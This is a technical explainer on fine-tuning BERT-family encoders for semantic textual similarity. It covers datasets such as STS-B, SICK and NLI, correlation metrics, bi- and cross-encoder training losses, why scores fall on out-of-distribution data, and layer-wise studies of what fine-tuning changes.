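# Fine-tuning BERT-family encoders for semantic similarity, and why their scores drop on new data

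## BERT, ALBERT and the task of scoring similarity

Semantic textual similarity is the task of scoring how close two texts are in meaning. Search engines use such scores, as do programs that grade short answers and researchers who measure how well a machine translation preserves the meaning of the original. The usual tools are BERT and its relatives, neural networks that learn general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text and then train much more briefly on sentence pairs that people have rated. Their scores then agree closely with human ratings on the benchmark that supplied the pairs, but the agreement is often weaker on other text.

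### What an encoder takes in and puts out

BERT is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and turns each piece of it into a vector, or list of numbers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google use a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, some whole words and some fragments. A tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, puts a special classification token in front and marks the end of each sentence with a separator. BERT looks up a vector for each token in a table, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main sizes, every vector has 768 numbers.

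The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the tokens on both sides of it, and the feed-forward part transforms each vector separately. The output is still one vector of 768 numbers per token, but each vector now depends on the whole text, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan". To compare whole sentences, people usually average the token vectors into a single vector, called a sentence embedding.

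BERT-base has about 110 million weights, which determine what its layers compute. Pre-training sets them using some 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The main task is masked-word prediction. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, and BERT has to predict the originals from the surrounding words. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture to reduce the mismatch between pre-training and later use, where the mask symbol never appears. Pre-training also includes a smaller task, next-sentence prediction, in which BERT decides whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first or came from somewhere else.

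Neither pretraining task trains BERT to give paraphrases similar vectors, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adapts the network to a particular job by continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset, with a new output layer on top. For similarity, the labels are human ratings and the output is a score. Training adjusts all 110 million of BERT's weights in small steps, along with those of the new layer. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each task in the benchmark suite that includes similarity, and they report that any result in their paper can be reproduced in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

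### ALBERT and RoBERTa

ALBERT, "A Lite BERT" (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), keeps this design but has about a ninth of the weights, mainly because it reuses layers. BERT's twelve layers each have their own weights, while ALBERT applies one set of layer weights twelve times, feeding the output of each pass into the next.

ALBERT also saves weights in the vocabulary table. BERT stores 768 numbers for each of 30,000 tokens, about 23 million in all. ALBERT factorises the table into 128 numbers per token (3.84 million) and one 128 by 768 matrix (about 0.1 million) that expands each token's vector to full width. In the variants Lan and colleagues trained, the network has 108 million weights with neither saving, 89 million with the smaller table alone, 31 million with layer sharing alone, and 12 million with both.

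With the small embedding table in place, sharing one layer's parameters across all twelve depths lowered the average score over five language tasks from 81.6 to 80.1. Most of the loss came from sharing the feed-forward part, and sharing only the attention part caused none. ALBERT does not save computation in proportion to its size, because a text still passes through the layer twelve times. ALBERT-base processed its training data only about 1.2 times as fast as BERT-base. During fine-tuning, a step that changes ALBERT's layer changes it at all twelve depths at once, whereas BERT's last layers can change a good deal while its early ones hardly change.

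Lan and colleagues also replaced next-sentence prediction, which they suspected BERT could solve by detecting a change of topic. ALBERT is instead trained to predict whether two consecutive segments of text have been swapped. A network trained only on the old task scored 52% on the new one, close to chance, while a network trained on the new task scored 79% on the old one.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was undertrained, and they trained for longer on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. They also dropped next-sentence prediction, drew a new random mask each time they reused a text, and enlarged the vocabulary to about 50,000 tokens.

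The sizes below come from *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022). Totals vary slightly between papers, depending on which output layers the count includes.

| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 108.9 million | 124.1 million | 11.1 million |
| Depth | 12 layers | 12 layers | 12 passes through one layer |
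| Vocabulary | 30,522 | 50,265 | 30,000 |
| Numbers stored per token | 768 | 768 | 128 |
| Pre-training exercises | masked words, next sentence | masked words | masked words, sentence order |

### The benchmark and its neighbours

The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, or STS-B, grew out of SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams run their language systems on the same data. SemEval included a similarity task every year from 2012 to 2017. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) selected 8,628 English sentence pairs from these tasks: 4,299 from news, 3,250 from image and video captions, and 1,079 from online forums. They split the pairs into 5,749 for training, 1,500 for development (choosing a model's settings) and 1,379 for the final test. BERT-base has roughly 19,000 weights for every training pair.

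Raters score each pair of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences say the same thing. A 4 means they differ in some unimportant detail, such as whether the two boys playing video games are on a couch, and a 3 means they differ in an important one. A 2 means they share some details, as when one sentence has birds flying out of the nest and the other has them flying into it. A 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they have nothing in common. In the 2017 round, five crowd workers rated each pair, and the average became the label.

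Cer and colleagues also list the source files. Of the 1,379 test pairs, 1,000 come from four collections (newswire paraphrases, headlines, video descriptions and image captions) that also supply most of the training pairs, so an STS-B score mostly measures performance on kinds of text found in the training data. The other 379 pairs, which are forum answers and a late batch of captions, come from files with no training pairs.

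SICK is the dataset researchers most often use alongside it. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, built about 10,000 sentence pairs to test how systems combine word meanings, and deliberately left out idioms and named entities. The sentences began as descriptions of images and videos. Annotators simplified them and wrote variants, for instance by negating a sentence or reordering its words so that the fish hunts the turtle instead of the reverse. Each pair has a rating from 1 to 5 for *relatedness* in meaning and a label for the logical relation between its sentences.

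Two much larger datasets have only the logical label. They were built for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the same scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Its successor, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, ranging from telephone calls to government reports. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) put only five of the genres in the training set, so that the test could compare familiar genres with unfamiliar ones. Both datasets are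 commonly used to train sentence embeddings, although neither includes similarity ratings. The STS-B test set includes 125 new pairings of SNLI sentences, so an encoder trained on SNLI may already have seen some of those sentences.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

Two correlation coefficients are used to compare a model's scores with human scores. Both run from −1 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of model scores against human scores follows a straight line. For human scores *x* and model scores *y*, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²), where each sum is over all pairs. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, so it depends only on how the two sets of scores order the pairs. When neither set has ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σ*d*² /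 (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

Here are five invented pairs with invented scores:

| Pair | Human score (rank) | Model score (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man slices an onion / Someone is cutting up an onion | 4.8 (1) | 0.93 (1) | 0 |
| The Leeds train is late / The train to Leeds will arrive an hour late | 4.0 (2) | 0.90 (3) | 1 |
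| A girl rides a horse / A girl feeds a horse | 2.0 (3) | 0.91 (2) | 1 |
| The minister resigned on Friday / The minister gave a speech on Friday | 1.2 (4) | 0.85 (4) | 0 |
| A cat sleeps on a sofa / Share prices fell in Tokyo | 0.0 (5) | 0.40 (5) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, or 90. Pearson for the same scores is only 75, because the model scores four of the pairs between 0.85 and 0.93 and the points lie far from a line. If the model gave the last pair 0.80 instead of 0.40, Pearson would rise to 88 and Spearman would not change.

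Published STS-B scores use two different measures. Cer and colleagues made Pearson the official one. Devlin and colleagues reported Spearman, with 85.8 for BERT-base, but the 81.0 they list as the previous best matches the Pearson score of the top system in Cer and colleagues' table. The two measures give similar scores for well-tuned models. In *Evaluation of BERT and ALBERT Sentence Embedding Performance on Downstream NLP Tasks*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found 84.66 (Spearman) and 84.86 (Pearson) for a BERT model tuned on STS-B. For weak embeddings the scores can differ widely, and one of their ALBERT variants scored 25 on Spearman and 4 on Pearson. Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016) had already warned in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity* that choosing a system by its Pearson score can mislead. Figures from here on are Spearman unless the text names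 Pearson.

### When data count as new

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Sources of similarity data can differ in several respects, which do not all affect a score in the same way.

The simplest case is a change of topic, which brings new words. Abe, Yokoi and colleagues (2022), in *Why is sentence similarity benchmark not predictive of application-oriented task performance?*, compared the vocabulary of STS-B with that of two other collections, one of machine translations and one of web search passages. Most pairs in both collections contained words that do not appear in STS-B. Sentences can also be harder because they are longer or more technical. Chandrasekaran and Mago (2020), in *Comparative analysis of word embeddings in assessing semantic similarity of complex sentences*, wrote a test of 50 sentence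 pairs from definitions of computing terms, and correlations on it were 10–20% lower.

A change in the distribution of scores is easier to overlook. If we remove the onion and cat pairs from the table above, which any system would get right, Spearman falls from 90 to 50, although the model still makes only one mistake, the order of the train and the horse. Real data can also have a narrow spread of ratings. In the 2017 competition, one Spanish–English set consisted of machine translations paired with their originals, and 53% of its pairs had the top rating. The best system reached a Pearson correlation of 34 there, against 83 on caption pairs in the same two languages. Those systems predate BERT, and Cer and colleagues attribute part of the failure to teams that ran the translations through a second translation program, which hid the errors. Still, when many ratings are nearly identical,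 there is little order for any model to recover.

Finally, the new data may define "similar" differently. Cer and colleagues give "night" and "day" as an example of words that are highly related but not particularly similar. SICK's raters scored relatedness. In web search, the label is a yes or no for whether a passage answers a query. Even a model that had learned STS-B's standard perfectly would score lower on such data.

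Scores do not always drop on data from a new source. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong NLI network from before BERT, on MultiNLI's five training genres. It scored 72.3% on new sentences from those genres and 72.1% on the five genres it had never seen. On SNLI, which was also out-of-distribution, it scored only 60.7%, while a copy trained on SNLI reached 86.7%.

### Three meanings of poor transfer

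People who say that a tuned encoder transfers poorly may mean any of three things. On STS-B, Choi and colleagues report a score of about 47 for BERT's averaged token vectors before fine-tuning and about 85 for the tuned model. Suppose the untuned model scores 50 on a new dataset.

If the tuned model scores 70 on the new data, that is 15 points lower than its benchmark score but still 20 points higher than before fine-tuning. The drop may reflect something the model failed to learn, or harder sentences, a narrow range of ratings or a different notion of similarity in the new data.

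If the tuned model scores 51 on the new data, the result is a *missing gain*. Fine-tuning added 38 points on the benchmark but almost none on the new data, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to STS-B.

If it scores 42, fine-tuning has done damage, meaning the encoder is now worse on this data than before tuning. That is a much stronger claim than that the score dropped. The tuned model's two test results are enough to show a drop, but showing that fine-tuning brought no gain or did damage also requires the untuned encoder's score on the new data.

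## How an encoder is tuned to score similarity

BERT can be fine-tuned on sentence pairs in two ways. A bi-encoder encodes each sentence into its own embedding and compares the two embeddings. A cross-encoder takes both sentences as one text and outputs a score without producing an embedding for either. Devlin and colleagues used a cross-encoder for their 2018 result on STS-B. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced the best-known bi-encoder version, fine-tuning BERT to produce sentence embeddings.

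### One training step in a bi-encoder

In an invented training pair, the sentences are "A woman plays the guitar on a stage" and "A woman is playing the guitar". Four raters give the pair a 4 and one gives it a 3, so its label is the mean, 3.8.

BERT processes the two sentences one at a time with the same weights. This setup is called a siamese network, and diagrams often draw it as two networks side by side. Pooling then reduces each sentence's token vectors to one embedding, usually by averaging them (mean pooling). Reimers and Gurevych also tried using the classification token's vector alone, and taking the largest value at each of the 768 positions. After tuning on STS-B, mean pooling scored 87.4 on the development pairs, the classification token 86.6 and the largest values 69.9. Before tuning, the classification token's vector scores only 16.5 on the STS-B test.

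The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings *u* and *v*, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A loss function then turns the score and the label into one number that is larger the further the model is from its target. Backpropagation works back through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would alter this loss. The training program averages the results over a batch of pairs, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Reimers and Gurevych used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 16. Choi and colleagues made ten passes over the STS-B training pairs in batches of 32, or about 1,800 updates.

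### One training step in a cross-encoder

Because a cross-encoder receives the two sentences as one text, attention in every layer can relate "plays" in one sentence to "is playing" in the other. A new output layer turns the classification token's final vector into a score, using one weight for each of the vector's 768 numbers. Fine-tuning updates the encoder and the output layer together.

The loss can be the squared difference between the score and the label. The *Loss Overview* for Sentence Transformers, the open-source library that began as the Sentence-BERT code, recommends binary cross-entropy instead. For a score *p* and a target *t*, both between 0 and 1, this loss is −*t* log *p* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*). With a target of 0.76 (3.8 divided by 5), the loss is lowest, at 0.55, when the score is also 0.76, and rises to 0.63 when the score is 0.90.

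### Why search uses bi-encoders

To find the two most similar sentences in a collection of 10,000, a cross-encoder has to process all 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Reimers and Gurevych put the time at about 65 hours on a V100 GPU. A bi-encoder processes each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds, and computing all the cosine similarities adds about 0.01 seconds.

The same difference appears when matching a new question against the 40 million already on the question-and-answer site Quora. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that a cross-encoder would take over 50 hours per query. With stored embeddings and an index, a search takes a few milliseconds.

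The disadvantage is that a bi-encoder compresses each sentence into 768 numbers without any information about the other sentence, and its best STS-B scores are a few points lower than a cross-encoder's. Search engines often use a bi-encoder to pick a shortlist and a cross-encoder, called a reranker in this role, to put it in order.

### Squared error against human ratings

The oldest of the usual objectives for a bi-encoder compares the cosine with the human rating. In Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, the maintainers first rescale the ratings from 0–5 to 0–1. For a pair with rating *r*, the loss is

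(cos(*u*, *v*) − *r*/5)²

The guitar pair is rated 3.8, so its target is 0.76. If the model gives it a cosine of 0.90, the loss is 0.14² = 0.0196, and the update pushes the two embeddings slightly apart. A pair rated 0 has a target of 0, so training moves the embeddings of unrelated sentences towards a right angle.

With this objective, the encoder learns a scoring scale fitted to one dataset. The target of 0.76 depends on how STS-B's raters understood a 3 and a 4, and raters given different instructions would have scored the same two sentences differently.

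Squared error also fits poorly with Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. Suppose two pairs have ratings of 3.8 and 3.6, and so targets of 0.76 and 0.72. A model that gives them cosines of 0.90 and 0.86 ranks them correctly, with an average loss of 0.0196. A model that gives them 0.74 and 0.75 ranks them incorrectly, but its average loss is 0.00065, about one-thirtieth as large.

CoSENT, a newer objective, trains directly on the order of the pairs. Wherever people rated one sentence pair above another in the same batch, it subtracts the higher-rated pair's cosine from the lower-rated pair's, multiplies the difference by 20 and raises *e* to that power. The loss is the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of these terms. In the example, it is 0.37 for the right order and 0.80 for the wrong one. Sentence Transformers' *Losses* recommends CoSENT over squared error, based only on informal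 experiments. It recommends AnglE on the same basis. AnglE is a variant that replaces the cosine with a difference of angles because the cosine hardly responds to small changes when it is near 1 or −1.

### Three-way classification on NLI data

SNLI and MultiNLI together offer more than a hundred times as many training pairs as STS-B, but their three labels are logical categories, so there is no number for the cosine to match. Reimers and Gurevych put a small classifier on top of the bi-encoder:

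*p* = softmax(*W*(*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|)), loss = −log *p*(correct label)

The input to the classifier is a list of 2,304 numbers, made up of the two embeddings and the absolute difference between them at each position. The matrix *W* turns the list into three numbers, one per label, and softmax turns those into probabilities by raising *e* to each number and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

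After training, the program discards *W* and scores new pairs by cosine similarity, which was not part of the loss. This seems to work mostly because of the term |*u* − *v*|. A classifier trained on *u* and *v* alone produced embeddings that scored 66.0 on the STS-B development pairs, and adding |*u* − *v*| raised the score to 80.8. Reimers and Gurevych explain that this term measures the distance between the two embeddings in each dimension, so training brings similar sentences closer together. However, Sentence Transformers' *Natural Language Inference* now calls the good embeddings from this loss "rather coincidental".

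The objective trains the encoder to separate NLI labels, which do not correspond to degrees of similarity. A sentence about birds flying out of a nest and one about birds flying into it get a 2 on STS-B's scale, but an NLI annotator might well label the pair a contradiction. A neutral pair may be a near-paraphrase with one added detail, or it may share little more than a subject, but the classifier is trained to give both the same label.

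### The contrastive loss

The third objective needs only pairs of texts that belong together. For each text, called the anchor, the training program takes its partner as the positive and treats the partners of all the other anchors in the batch as negatives. The loss for an anchor *a* with positive *b* is

−log( exp(cos(*a*, *b*)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(*a*, *c*)/τ) )

where *c* runs over the positive and all the negatives, and τ, the temperature, is a small fixed number. The fraction is the probability that a softmax over the candidates gives to the positive. The same formula goes by the names InfoNCE and multiple negatives ranking loss.

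Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor and two negatives have 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.05 gives 16, 14 and 6. Their exponentials are about 8,890,000, 1,200,000 and 400, so the positive's share of the total is 0.88 and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13.

Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the total. At a temperature of 0.05, the negative at 0.7 is pushed about 3,000 times as strongly as the one at 0.3. At a temperature of 1 the ratio would be only 1.5, and much of the training would go into pushing away sentences that are already far away. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) tested several temperatures on the STS-B development pairs. A model trained at 0.05 scored 86.2 and one trained at 1 scored 64.0.

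Easy negatives therefore contribute very little, a problem that *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) also describes for search models. The remedy is to add hard negatives, texts that resemble the anchor but mean something else. NLI data already contain them. For the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the positive is "Some men are playing a sport", which follows from the caption, and the hard negative is "A group of men playing a baseball game", which contradicts it. Gao and colleagues trained in batches of 512 such triples, so each anchor had one positive and 1,023 negatives. Adding the contradictions raised the development score from 84.9 to 86.2.

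Some negatives in a batch are false. If two of the 512 anchors describe football matches, the loss pushes each away from the other's caption, even if the two captions mean nearly the same thing. One fix is to find these pairs with a second, already trained embedding model and leave them out of the sum.

The contrastive loss trains the encoder to rank sentences by their similarity to the anchor. Only the gaps between the cosines matter, so the loss would not change if all three in the example fell by 0.2. This ranking is coarser than the one STS-B tests, because the loss only rewards placing the positive above everything else, not placing a sentence that shares half the anchor's meaning above one that shares none.

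Contrastive training can work without labelled pairs. Gao and colleagues passed each sentence through BERT twice with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random tenth of the values inside the network to zero. The two passes give slightly different vectors for the same sentence, and these serve as anchor and positive.

### NLI data first, STS-B second

For STS-B, Sentence-BERT first trains the encoder for one pass over the NLI pairs with the classification loss. It then drops the classifier and continues training the encoder on STS-B with squared error.

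The model is trained on NLI data first and STS-B second. The NLI data have many sentences but no degrees of similarity, and they give roughly 60,000 updates in batches of 16. STS-B has graded ratings for few sentences, and its run is far shorter. It comes last because it teaches the model the similarity scale used in the benchmark, and a long NLI run afterward would probably erase much of that scale.

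Reimers and Gurevych compared this sequence with training on STS-B alone. Adding the NLI stage raised the STS-B test score by 0.7 points for the bi-encoder built on BERT-base and by 4.0 points for the cross-encoder. A model that completes both stages has been trained on STS-B ratings, so its test score is an in-distribution result. The score of a model trained only on NLI is closer to a test of transfer.

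Gao and colleagues trained their models with a loss that used no similarity ratings, but they still used ratings to choose which version to keep. Every 250 steps they measured the score on the STS-B development pairs, and they selected the version that did best.

### What current embedding models use

The main methods above, from BERT's cross-encoder to SimCSE, date from 2018 to 2021. The papers on CoSENT, AnglE and filtering false negatives with a second model appeared in 2024. Contrastive training has become the usual way to train general-purpose embedding models, partly because pairs of related texts are much cheaper to collect than human ratings.

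The starting network has changed as well. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's embedding models, which are built on large language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In these networks each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's vector is used as the embedding because it is the only one that reflects the whole text. The user can put an instruction in front of a query to specify what should count as relevant, which a BERT model tuned on STS-B cannot take into account.

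Their loss is the contrastive loss with other queries in the batch also included in the sum. To limit false negatives, it leaves out any candidate whose cosine similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1. Training began with about 150 million text pairs written by another language model, including pairs for semantic similarity, and continued with about 12 million selected for quality. The same family includes a cross-encoder, used as a reranker. It reads the instruction, the query and a document together, and scores the document by comparing the probability that the next word is "yes" with the probability that it is "no".

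Models from 2026 mostly vary this recipe. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) presents a Persian search model that starts from the smallest Qwen3 embedding model and uses the plain contrastive loss, with only in-batch negatives and SimCSE's temperature of 0.05. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses two stages of contrastive training before a third that mixes semantic similarity with search, classification and clustering. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text* (2026) combines the contrastive loss with distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the embeddings of a larger one. It has separate sets of added weights for search and for matching similar texts, so users choose between two notions of similarity when they compute an embedding.

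## What tuning changes inside the network

Any of these training methods can change every weight in the encoder, but most of the change happens in the last few layers, and much of it rearranges information that pre-training had already put into the vectors. The evidence on layers comes mostly from tasks other than similarity, while the evidence on rearrangement includes a study of STS-B.

### Which layers change

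In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tuned a separate copy of BERT-base on each of three tasks and compared each copy with the original. The tasks were MultiNLI (MNLI); SQuAD, which involves finding the answer to a question inside a passage; and dependency parsing, which involves identifying which other word in the sentence each word depends on.

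A probe is a small classifier that takes a frozen network's vectors as input and learns to predict a linguistic label, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe does well, the vectors must contain that information. Merchant and colleagues ran eight kinds of probe on the original model and on three tuned models. In 21 of the 24 comparisons the tuned model scored lower, usually by half a point or more out of 100 but never by more than 2.9. These losses are small. Two tuning runs from the same starting weights can differ by 0.7 points, and a probe given only BERT's input table, without the layers above it, scores 6 to 24 points lower.

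Tuning leaves most of BERT's linguistic knowledge in place, but the tuned model may not use it, since a probe can pick up information that the model's output layer doesn't use. Merchant and colleagues point to earlier studies in which tuned models relied on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share.

Probes also detect only what the researcher thought to test. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks without any labels. Merchant and colleagues passed the same text through the original and the tuned model and sampled 5,000 tokens at random. For each model they computed the cosine between every pair of those tokens, about 12.5 million numbers, and took the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A result of 1 means that both networks arrange the tokens in the same pattern. If tuning only rotated the whole space, every vector would change but the result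 would still be 1, which is appropriate because rotation doesn't change cosine scores either.

On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input hardly changed after tuning on MNLI, SQuAD or parsing. After MNLI, even the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 with the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and diverged sharply after it, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. For MNLI and SQuAD, the change was larger on text from the tuning dataset.

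Fine-tuning can change layers that could have stayed fixed without hurting performance. To find out how many layers need to change, Merchant and colleagues froze the input embedding table and the lowest layers, tuned the rest, and repeated this with more layers frozen each time. MNLI accuracy held up until the freezing reached the last two layers. The SQuAD score fell clearly once only three layers could change, and the parsing score fell with fewer layers frozen. They also removed the upper layers and tuned what remained. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model on MNLI, and five on SQuAD, which suggests that most MNLI pairs need little processing.

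The layers closest to the loss change most, perhaps partly because gradients tend to weaken as they propagate back from the output.

None of these three tasks is similarity scoring. MNLI comes closest, but the MNLI model was a cross-encoder that chose one of three labels and never ranked pairs by degree. More recent work on sentence embeddings fills some of the gap. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, trained MPNet, which has BERT-base's architecture, using the contrastive loss. Each positive pair was two excerpts from the same scientific abstract. Tuning raised the accuracy of predicting an abstract's topic, based on its ten nearest neighbours, from 37.4% to 58.9%. Tuning only the last 2 of the 12 layers did almost as well.

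González-Márquez and colleagues also tested the vectors from every layer before and after tuning. The difference tuning made was almost zero in the early layers and grew towards the top. On similarity benchmarks, the second-to-last layer gave the best embeddings, slightly ahead of the last. Nearly all of the improvement on a broad set of embedding benchmarks came in the first 100 batches, about a minute of training.

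Later layers also change most in other networks. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compares BERT-base before and after tuning on text classification. The cosine similarity between the two models' average activations starts near 1.0 and drops noticeably beyond layer 10, most steeply for a model that sorts news by topic. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the largest changes are in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where a similarity measure that equals 1 for an unchanged layer is between 0.7 and 0.9.

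Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, further trained encoders that other researchers had already tuned for sentences. The final layer was already by far the best for retrieval, and the new training widened its lead. Their set-up slightly favours a wider lead because they gave each layer a learning rate 10% lower than the layer above it, so the lowest of the 12 layers had about a third of the highest layer's rate.

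A change that looks modest on these measures can still have a large effect on the score. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, tuned BERT-base as a cross-encoder on STS-B and reached a Pearson correlation of 88.8 on held-out pairs. When they froze the encoder and trained only two new layers on top of it, the correlation was 19.7. The frozen encoder did better on MNLI, with 54.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the tuned one and about 33% for guessing. The untuned classification token is of very little use for similarity, as Devlin and colleagues had warned, and two extra layers cannot make up for that.

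Fukuhata and Kano also fed the tuned model's lower layers directly into its output layer. On STS-B, the score stayed about level between layers 12 and 11 and fell sharply only between layers 5 and 4. Much of the information the task requires is therefore present by the middle of the tuned encoder, which fits poorly with the idea that only the top two layers matter. They tested the frozen encoder only at its final layer, though, so it is unclear how much of layer 5's usefulness came from tuning.

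The studies above all looked at networks whose layers each have their own weights, so their findings may not apply to ALBERT, whose layers all share one set of weights.

### How labelled examples move

RSA gives one number per layer and does not show where individual examples go. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tracked the examples by label. They tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 12, on tagging parts of speech, naming grammatical relations, two tasks about the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types. Their method divides the vectors into non-overlapping groups, each with a single label. If there are as many groups as labels, straight boundaries can separate the labels, and more groups mean a more tangled layout.

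In the smallest BERT, part-of-speech tagging needed 3,936 groups before tuning and 20 after. In BERT-base, four of the five tasks had one group per label from the start, so a classifier could already have separated them, but tuning still pushed the groups further apart. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that wider gaps allow more boundaries that fit the labels, so the one the classifier learns is more likely to work on new examples.

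The groups kept roughly the same layout after tuning. Zhou and Srikumar correlated the distances between all the groups before tuning with the distances after it. For BERT-base, the correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the top layers.

Zhou and Srikumar applied the same comparison to training and test examples. In an untuned BERT with four layers, the two sets had very similar layouts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 on the four tasks where they could measure it. After tuning, the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.78. The lowest was for one of the preposition tasks, which was also the only case in their experiments where tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%. They acknowledge that one case cannot establish a cause. Still, every correlation fell, so tuning organises the examples it trains on differently from examples it has not seen, even when both come from the same dataset.

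Another of their experiments shows the damage most clearly. The task was to assign a preposition one of 40 function labels. A classifier on top of the untuned BERT-base scored 87.75%. Tuning the encoder on the same task beforehand raised the score to 89.58%, and tuning it on a closely related preposition task raised it to 88.53%. Tuning it on part-of-speech tagging lowered the score to 83.24%. Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, so the training moved them together and shrank the gaps around all 40 function labels.

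By the same logic, training on similarity data could erase a distinction. STS-B's raters give a 4 to sentences that differ only in an unimportant detail, so training on their scores moves such sentences close together, even though the detail may matter in another collection. This is an analogy from a task with labels to one with scores, and Zhou and Srikumar did not test it.

The loss need not be permanent, since an encoder that has drifted towards one task can apparently still learn another if it gets labelled data for it. Fukuhata and Kano tuned BERT-base first on one of seven other tasks and then on STS-B. Its Pearson correlation on STS-B was between 87.2 and 88.3, compared with 88.8 when they tuned it on STS-B directly.

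### Isotropy before and after tuning

A set of vectors is isotropic if it spreads evenly over all directions of the space, and anisotropic if it is concentrated in some of them. The simplest check is the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which should be near 0 in an isotropic space. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains why this check matters. Suppose the vectors for one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, that would mean the word's vector hardly depends on its context. But if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the word's vectors are less similar to each other than the vectors of random words are.

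Crowding by itself does not lower a Spearman score, because it can leave the order of the cosines unchanged. It lowers the score when the directions that dominate the vectors reflect something other than meaning, such as word frequency in untuned BERT and RoBERTa.

The main study of isotropy and tuning uses STS-B. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base for three passes over the data, in the bi-encoder arrangement with mean pooling and cosine scores. They argue that the average cosine can mislead, and they use a measure based on principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each such direction *u* they compute

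*F*(*u*) = Σ exp(*u*·*w*)

where *w* runs over all the token vectors. The isotropy score is the smallest *F* divided by the largest, so a perfectly even space scores 1.

For the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), *F* is *e*² + *e*⁻² + 1 + 1, or about 9.5, along the first axis and about 4.3 along the second, which gives an isotropy of 0.45. Stretching the two short vectors to length 2 raises *F* along the second axis to about 9.5, so the isotropy becomes 1. The angles between the vectors don't change, so their average cosine stays the same.

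Tuning raised BERT's score on the STS-B development pairs from 54.14 to 84.41. BERT's isotropy rose from 0.000011 to 0.0041, a large relative increase but still far from 1, the value for a perfectly even space. RoBERTa's score rose from 33.99 to 81.08, though its isotropy after tuning was only 0.00033. A more even space therefore cannot be the main reason tuned models score well.

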